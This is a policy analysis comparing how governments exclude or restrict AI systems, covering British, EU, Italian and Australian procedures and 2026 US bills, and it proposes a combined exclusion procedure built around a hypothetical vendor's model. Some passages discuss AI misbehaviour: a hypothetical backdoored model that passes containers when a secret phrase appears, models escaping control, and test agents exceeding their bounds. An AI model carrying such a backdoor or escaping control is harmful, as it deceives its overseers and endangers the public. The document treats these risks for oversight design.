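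A company has 28 days to ask the High Court to review an order. LetterOne, an investment company with sanctioned Russian shareholders, brought the first full challenge after the government made it sell a regional broadband firm, and lost in November 2024. British judges, like American ones, defer heavily to ministers on national security.

The Cabinet Office publishes figures every year. In the year to March 2025 it received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals and issued 17 final orders, nearly all of which allowed the deal with conditions. The minister doesn't seem to use the power casually, though we can't tell from these figures whether the 17 decisions were right.

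### British debarment from public contracts

The investment law wouldn't help if the government distrusted Lantern but Tidewell's owners stayed the same. Britain could instead use the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. It lets a minister put a supplier that threatens national security on a public debarment list. The entry must describe the contracts it covers, so the minister could keep Lantern out of ports but leave it in school libraries.

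The National Security Unit for Procurement, also in the Cabinet Office, investigates. The supplier gets notice of the investigation and can respond. The minister then writes a report and generally publishes it, leaving out sensitive material. After telling the supplier the decision, the minister must wait eight working days before adding its name to the list. During that time the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision.

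The supplier also has 30 days to appeal, usually to the High Court, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. Tidewell couldn't win by showing that the engineers had misread the blank weight column, unless the mistake was serious enough to make the decision unlawful. The court can hear secret evidence in a closed session with a special advocate.

The act also stops smaller public bodies from rejecting a bidder as a security threat on their own. A town council, for example, must first notify a minister, who has to agree that the threat exists. This prevents a local official from labeling a supplier dangerous on little evidence. The debarment power is hard to judge because the debarment list was still empty in the months after it opened.

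### Italy and Australia act on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and its chatbot soon topped the app-store charts. Italy restricted the chatbot on January 30, and Australia banned it from government devices on February 4. Both acted about eight months before American evaluators published their tests of DeepSeek's models.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. On January 28 it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient. On January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

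The companies could therefore answer questions but not comment on the order before it took effect. They could appeal to an Italian court. The Garante had good grounds for acting quickly, because EU privacy law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe, and a company that denies this is unlikely to follow the law. The Garante didn't have to show that the model was dangerous, and its order didn't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy on their own computer.

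In March 2023 the Garante had issued a similar order against an American company, OpenAI, over ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. The earlier order is some evidence that the Garante wasn't simply targeting China.

Australia used an internal rule to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices. The head of the Department of Home Affairs issued a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security policy for its own departments. Departments had to remove the products, block new installations and report when they had finished. They could seek exceptions for work such as law enforcement. The direction didn't cover the public or some government-owned bodies, such as Australia Post.

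The direction's published explanation was very short. It cited "threat and risk analysis" and found an "unacceptable level of security risk", but the government didn't publish the analysis. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the approach didn't depend on the product's country of origin. People outside the government can't check this, because the direction didn't compare DeepSeek with any other chatbot. DeepSeek had no right to notice or a reply, and a court challenge would be difficult because the company had no right to have its product on government phones.

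The lack of process is easier to accept in Australia's case than it would be for a public ban, since an employer can decide which apps its staff install. There was also a good reason to act first, because staff can't undo pasting a confidential document into a chatbot. But several Australian states soon announced similar bans, so the federal direction had effects well beyond the departments it covered. Publishing a short explanation within a few weeks would have taken little effort.

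### How they do on the five tests

| Procedure | Accuracy | Fairness to those affected | Resistance to misuse | Speed | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | Evaluation against written rules | At least 10 working days to respond, except in emergencies | Other countries and the Commission can object | 15 working days at most to fix a breach; no deadline for the evaluation | Protects business secrets |
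| EU Commission | Deep access to the model | At least 21 days to answer before a fine, with access to the file | One institution investigates and decides, but courts can change a fine | No overall deadline; urgent bans possible | Outside lawyers and engineers can see business secrets |
| British investment review | Intelligence and other departments' advice | Companies can respond but may not know the evidence | One minister decides | Usually 30 working days; up to 105 without the buyer's consent | Closed court hearings possible |
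| British debarment | Investigation and written report | Notice, a reply and time to seek suspension | One minister decides; report generally public | No overall deadline | Redactions and closed hearings |
| Italian order | Relied on the companies' own answer | Questions first, but no reply to the order itself | Independent authority | Two days | Needed no secret evidence |
| Australian direction | Unpublished analysis | None for the supplier | One official decides; no comparison with rivals | About two weeks after release | Kept all the analysis secret |

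On paper, the Commission's procedure is the best of these for finding out what a model does, but the Commission has yet to complete a case under it. Italy and Australia were much faster because they had simpler questions to answer. Italy's Garante had to determine whether a company accepted European privacy law, and Australia had to decide whether it was willing to risk government data on a new app. Neither had to test the model, so their speed is little guide to how long it should take to decide whether an AI system is dangerous.

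Other countries could adopt several of these features through ordinary legislation. Congress could give evaluators a right to a model's weights when an agency proposes to exclude the model, or let outside engineers read confidential evidence alongside the supplier's lawyers. Congress could also copy Britain's eight-day pause before a listing takes effect. A pause that short would rarely endanger anyone if the agency could separately suspend the product in an emergency.

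The independence of the European bodies would be harder to copy. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments and require data-protection authorities to be independent. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't give an American version of Italy's Garante the same protection. The round of objections among EU countries also depends on having many governments in a single market. American states could comment on a federal ban, but Congress would have to give them a formal role, and they have no foreign intelligence services.

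Britain's narrow right of appeal also depends on its constitution, under which Parliament can usually decide how far courts may review a minister's decision. But if Congress limited appeals to mistakes of law, Tidewell could probably still argue, as Ralls did, that the government had denied it a fair hearing.

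## Which institutional design would work best for AI?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export-control law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that in practice the order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. Bullock, a legal researcher, accepts that the security flaw behind the order may have been serious, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers written for other purposes and that the company got no due process.

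An executive order ten days earlier had disclaimed any intention to license AI models. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway. The libertarian Cato Institute concluded that Congress should set up a reasoned and transparent process.

Congress could choose among five designs. It could reform the existing interagency council, create a regulator, require officials to get a court's approval before acting, give the fact-finding to a separate technical investigator, or pass laws that ban systems by name.

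### The bills and their status

| Text | Closest design | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Regulator | In two House committees since July; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator that licenses models | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator | House discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Court approval | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
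| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Technical investigator, with some licensing | Senate bill from September 2025, not passed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Interagency council | Bill from June 2025, not passed |
| Section 1532 of the defense act for 2026 | Ban by the legislature | Law since December 2025 |

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027.

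### A reformed interagency council

The best argument for keeping the Federal Acquisition Security Council is that it already has the right members, including the intelligence agencies, which would hear first about a foreign plot, and departments that run the systems in question. Congress could fix much of what is wrong with it with three small additions: a deadline, a recorded vote and a duty to publish dissents.

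The No Adversarial AI Act would also have the council keep a public list of AI systems from companies under the control of foreign adversaries such as China. Agencies couldn't buy or use a listed system, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A company could get off the list by showing that no adversary controls it. Whether an adversary controls a company is mostly a question about ownership, so the council can answer it reasonably well without a laboratory. But the bill wouldn't help anyone decide whether an American model is dangerous, or whether a downloaded Chinese model is safe on an isolated computer.

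Adding more votes also wouldn't make the council independent, because every member works for the President.

### A regulator or licensing board

Bullock argues that the government may soon need to regulate AI in earnest and that it can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. A standing regulator would have staff who already know the models when a crisis comes. It could also write rules that apply to every developer, which would leave officials less room to single out a company they dislike.

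Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private evaluators. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records and systems. The evaluator would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

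The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

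The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order needs only a preliminary view of the evidence. The Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must justify the order and hand over all the information behind it. The provisional order lapses within 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

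These time limits are better than anything in the procurement laws, but the court review is worse. Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company would have lost its model for that whole period, and most of its objections would never reach a court. The Secretary would also pick the hearing officer.

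A full licensing system goes further by requiring approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do this for advanced models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Companies would know what they had to prove, and customers wouldn't lose a model they had built their work around. But every safe model would have to wait for approval too, and large companies can bear the wait more easily than small ones.

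None of these regulators would be independent in the usual sense. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order against Anthropic. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a separate commission with power to block models would probably be under the President's control too. The power to withhold a license would also give a regulator a lot of leverage over the companies that need one.

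### Approval by a court first

Judges are the only decision-makers considered here whom a President can't dismiss. If officials need a court's approval before they act, they have to prepare their evidence before anyone is harmed. The Pentagon would have struggled to persuade a skeptical judge with its four-page memo on Anthropic.

Anthropic's draft bill uses this design. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft takes the casualty and damage thresholds from California law.

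*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use. In the rule for weighing the two mistakes, this means the draft tells the judge to count C but not L. The objection is a little too strong, because Commerce has to prove a catastrophic risk before the judge weighs anything. But a judge deciding a close case should consider both harms.

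The evidence may be a bigger problem. Under the draft, evaluators would have to register with Commerce but wouldn't need a license, and an AI company could choose and pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The government would then have to meet a demanding standard in court with evidence from an evaluator the company had picked.

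Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and litigate afterward, because some AI disasters can't be undone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had compared the draft to the law on workplace safety. Under that law, officials who find an imminent danger ask a judge for an order, which can be granted without notice for up to five days, so courts can act quickly. The disagreement is mostly about how much the government should have to prove on the first day. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on that point, because a judge can lift a five-day halt but nobody can recall stolen weights.

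Cimino defended limits on the power to halt models, saying it "should be guarded against abuse", but agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to revise the language that overrides state laws, but offered only more discussion about blocking models.

He also wrote that the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. But according to Stanciuc, it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the draft wouldn't have prevented either of the government's 2026 actions against Anthropic, because the Pentagon used purchasing law and Commerce used export controls.

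The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. The July text would make the Act the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Pentagon gave a different reason for excluding Claude.

Courts also do worse when they hear only one side. The court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure doesn't suggest much resistance, though officials may have prepared the applications carefully and judges often asked for changes.

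### A separate technical investigator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause. It can't ground aircraft or fine anyone. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and the Transportation Department, which includes the aviation regulator, must respond within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Because the investigators are separate from the regulator, they don't have to defend a rule they wrote or a contract they signed.

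The board also lets engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help with the fact-finding, but not their lawyers. The people who built the plane can explain readings that others wouldn't understand, while the board's own staff write the conclusions. For an AI model, this would address the problem that a lawyer with a security clearance can't ask the client's engineers what a log entry means.

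The closest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start standardized tests, some classified, for dangers such as loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers couldn't release such a model without taking part, so the bill also has an element of licensing. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September.

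The comparison with aviation has limits. Crash investigators examine a wreck and often take a year or more, while an AI investigator would usually have only weeks to judge something that hasn't happened yet. An official can also ignore a report, and a President who dislikes the findings can cut the laboratory's budget or appoint a friend to run it.

### A ban on named systems by Congress

Congress has the best claim to decide what risks the country should accept. Hundreds of members have to agree in public to pass a ban, so one angry official can't impose it alone. A ban passed by Congress is also harder to trade away, since a President who wants a favor from the affected company can't repeal a law.

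Section 1532 names DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, and requires the Pentagon to keep their AI off its systems. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI in Pentagon work, with waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Congress has used the same method against Kaspersky and Huawei.

The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person without a trial. Kaspersky argued that the law banning its products did this, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2018 because Congress could reasonably have been trying to protect government computers. So a law that names a supplier can survive if a court can reasonably see it as preventive. But such a law gives the company no right to see or answer the evidence, and a mistaken ban lasts until Congress passes another law. The law can also go out of date quickly, because the leading Chinese model changes every few months. And the ban has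 no effect if the President won't enforce it, as happened with TikTok.

### First case: a suspected back door

Suppose an informer tells the FBI that someone at Tidewell has trained Lantern to pass any container whose manifest includes a secret phrase. Nobody knows the phrase, and Tidewell can change Lantern remotely.

The council would see the informer's report and could judge how far to trust it, but it has no laboratory and no deadline. A licensing board would probably have approved Lantern already, because its testers wouldn't have known which phrase to type. An investigator is much better placed, because it could compare versions, search the training data for odd examples and find out who added them. But failing to find a phrase wouldn't prove that none exists, so somebody else must decide how much doubt to accept.

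A court could order a halt the same day under a rule like the one for workplaces. Under Anthropic's draft, it could do so only if the smuggling amounted to one of the listed catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover Lantern if Tidewell trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. Most of the AI products that agencies buy probably fall below that threshold or run on another company's model. Congress would be too slow, and a public debate would warn the culprit.

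### Second case: a vendor that refuses the terms

Now suppose Lantern works perfectly, but Tidewell won't remove the clause that forbids using Lantern to select crew members for questioning. The Harbor Service wants to label the company a security risk.

A judge would see no catastrophe and refuse, which protects Tidewell more than any other design would. Council members who are happy with Lantern might also refuse, unless the President had already taken a side. A regulator would find no broken rule, although it could later misuse its power by making "any lawful use" a condition of every license. An investigator could establish that Tidewell cannot switch Lantern off, which is the fact the Pentagon got wrong about Claude, but could not help decide whether a supplier should set such limits.

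Congress is the right body to decide whether officials may choose crew members this way, but it should not punish Tidewell for its view. The dispute can be resolved without any of these bodies, because the Harbor Service can buy a different product and require in its contracts that every supplier permit the use it needs. That requirement would also cover products inside a contractor's larger system, and the need to cover those products is the Pentagon's best reason for wanting more than a canceled contract.

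### Third case: one system for the whole government

Finally, suppose the White House budget office proposes that every agency use Lantern to read incoming documents.

The budget office chairs the council, so the same office would propose the mandate and run the review. The other members do know their own paperwork, and some would object to losing tools they like. A licensing board could certify that Lantern is safe, but that wouldn't justify requiring it. A court would probably hear only from a losing bidder. The investigator could produce the evidence a mandate most needs by testing Lantern against its rivals on real documents, with real staff, and publishing the scores.

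Congress is more useful here than in the other two cases. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress prohibit certain government uses of AI by default and approve exceptions one system at a time. The executive would describe the system, its guardrails, its authorized users and its permitted modifications, and members could change the terms before voting. People affected by a mandate could then complain to their members of Congress. This process would be far too slow for ordinary software, and senators from Tidewell's home state would no doubt support Lantern whatever its merits.

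### Where each design fails

| Design | Slow | Weak | Open to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency council | No deadline unless Congress adds one | No laboratory; nobody represents the public | An order from the President |
| Regulator or licensing board | Safe models wait too | Rare triggers; products below the size threshold | Bargaining over licenses; pressure from large developers |
| Court approval first | Hours or weeks, depending on the proof required | Technical questions, especially with evidence from only one side | Companies that control the evidence |
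| Technical investigator | Weeks or months | Can't stop anything | Budget cuts; a loyal director; officials who choose the question |
| Ban by Congress | Months or years | No rebuttal; outdated names; depends on enforcement | Lobbying and punishment by headline |

The investigator is the most valuable single addition. It helps in all three cases, the only power it needs is access to the product, and its report would improve decisions under every other design. Somebody else still has to weigh the risk and give the order. In government purchasing, the council is the natural body to do that, with a court to review its decisions afterward.

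### A combined procedure for exclusions

Each step is labeled as either precedent, meaning an existing law or agency already does something similar, or this reference's own inference. The deadlines are inferences unless the text names a source.

1. Referral (precedent; the disclosures are inference). Any agency head can refer a system to the council, as now. The referral must identify any competitor that supplied evidence and any negotiation under way with the supplier. It must also state whether the complaint concerns the system, the supplier or the terms. If it concerns only the terms, the council sends it back to the agency's contracting office.

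2. Independent technical report, in 21 days (precedent in aviation; inference for exclusions). A government laboratory that neither buys AI nor negotiates with suppliers answers one question: how likely is the harm in the referral, and what would reduce it? It can demand the weights, as the European Commission can. Tidewell's engineers help with the facts but not the conclusions. The report doesn't recommend for or against a ban. If the fear is about ownership or foreign law, the intelligence agencies write that part under their usual standards.

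3. Notice (precedent). Tidewell gets the proposed order, the report, the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest. The notice stays private, as it does under FASCSA.

4. Rebuttal, in 30 days (precedent; the wider hearing is inference). Tidewell answers in writing, and can name a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer to read the secret part where that wouldn't expose a source. Agencies that depend on Lantern can also reply in confidence.

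5. Mitigation, in 7 days (precedent for considering it; inference for testing it). The laboratory estimates how much risk would remain if the agency accepted Tidewell's offer. With that estimate in the file, officials couldn't easily dismiss milder measures in one bare sentence, as Hegseth did.

6. Joint decision, in 14 days (precedent for several signatures; inference for the deadlock rule). A one-agency exclusion needs the agency head and a council member from another department. A government-wide exclusion needs the three officials who can issue such orders now, plus a recorded majority of the council. Nobody who is negotiating with Tidewell can vote. If the officials can't agree, there is no exclusion, though any agency can still stop using Lantern itself.

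7. Published reasons (precedent in Britain). The officials publish the order, the votes, any dissent and an unclassified version of the report. If they reject the laboratory's conclusion, they explain why. The order takes effect after a pause of eight working days, copied from the British law.

8. Court review (precedent; the change in deference is inference). The case goes to the D.C. Circuit, as FASCSA cases do. The judges defer to officials about how much risk is acceptable. They defer much less when officials contradict the laboratory on a technical fact without giving a good reason.

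9. Expiry and retest (precedent for expiry in other laws; inference for the test). The order ends after a year unless officials make a new finding, based on a new report about the version then on sale. If Tidewell repairs Lantern sooner, it can ask for a retest. Officials then answer within 14 days of the result, the time the July FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary to rule on a request to lift an order.

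From referral to decision, the steps with deadlines take 72 days, which is less than CFIUS or Commerce allows for a full case.

Congress would have to change the law for some of this. In particular, the first step sends disputes about terms back to the contracting office, but section 4713 doesn't require that under the D.C. Circuit's current reading.

### The emergency track

Any agency could disconnect Lantern from its own network immediately and without a hearing, because it would only be turning off a tool. The agency would preserve a copy first. To bind other agencies or contractors the same day, one of the three officials would sign a temporary order and explain in writing what Tidewell would do if warned in advance. Tidewell would get notice within 72 hours.

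A federal judge then has five days to decide whether that explanation is specific and plausible, but doesn't have to decide whether the back door exists. The five-day limit comes from pilots' emergency appeals. Using a judge instead of a safety board is an inference from *Slaughter*. This sequence gives Mowshowitz the immediate halt he wants and gives a company in Anthropic's position outside review within days.

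The temporary order expires after 45 days, and officials can't issue another on the same facts. Both limits come from the FRONTIER Act. The ordinary track takes longer than 45 days, so the laboratory would report in 10 days and Tidewell would have 14 to reply, leaving three weeks for everything else.

### The mandate track

To mandate an AI system, an agency must first state the capability it needs, and the laboratory then compares the available products on that task in a public trial. Rival suppliers, staff and groups that represent the people affected get the results and 30 days to respond. If several products are good enough, the agency requires the capability and lets offices choose among the products. Competition law already supports this approach for purchases, but the public trial is an inference.

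If officials still want one product across the whole government, Congress would vote on it, roughly as LawAI proposes. The mandate would begin in a few offices, include a tested way to stop using the product, and end after two years unless a second trial supports it. This much of the design is inference. An order forcing an unwilling supplier to deliver would instead follow the Defense Production Act. The supplier would first get a short hearing, and the government could not make it retrain a model.

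### Objections

Seventy-two days is long enough in AI that Tidewell may be selling a different version by the end, while officials are still defending a report about the old one. The emergency track helps only with urgent cases, and officials will be tempted to call everything urgent. The Pentagon claimed urgency when it excluded Anthropic, yet gave itself six months to remove Claude. The five-day review is meant to discourage such claims. The full procedure should not apply to every purchase, only to orders that name a supplier and bind people outside the agency that made the complaint.

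A laboratory that holds several companies' model weights is also an attractive target for thieves. Even Britain's AI Security Institute failed to keep its own test agents within bounds in July. The FRONTIER Act lets developers insist that auditors work on their premises without copying anything, and the laboratory could do most of its testing that way. The company could then watch the tests, though, unless it had to switch off its logging, which the European Commission can require. The laboratory doesn't need the informer's name, but enough people would read the summary to put some sources at risk, so in a few cases officials would be right to leave a dangerous product unlabeled and just stop using it.

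The scarcity of experts may be the most serious objection. AI companies pay far more than the government, and the people best able to examine Lantern may have worked for Tidewell's competitor last year. The Pentagon has struggled to fill ten jobs in its central oversight office. Bullock's warning that expertise takes a long time to build applies to this procedure as much as to the status quo, so the laboratory would be slow and sometimes wrong in its first year or two. But there should be few cases, since agencies published only one FASCSA order in the law's first seven years. Twenty good engineers with outside specialists on call could probably handle a few exclusions a year, but not the mandates as well.

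When a laboratory, a council, three officials and a court all have a part in a decision, each can blame another for a bad result. The government already has some experience of divided responsibility. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another worked to give agencies more access to them. The procedure makes the officials who sign an order responsible for it, but nobody signs a decision to do nothing. If the council deadlocks over Lantern and a bomb gets through, the public will want to know who let it happen, and blaming another department for refusing to agree will be a poor answer. A recorded vote would identify who refused, but it would also push cautious officials to ban too much, because they would expect more blame for the bomb than for Tidewell's bankruptcy.
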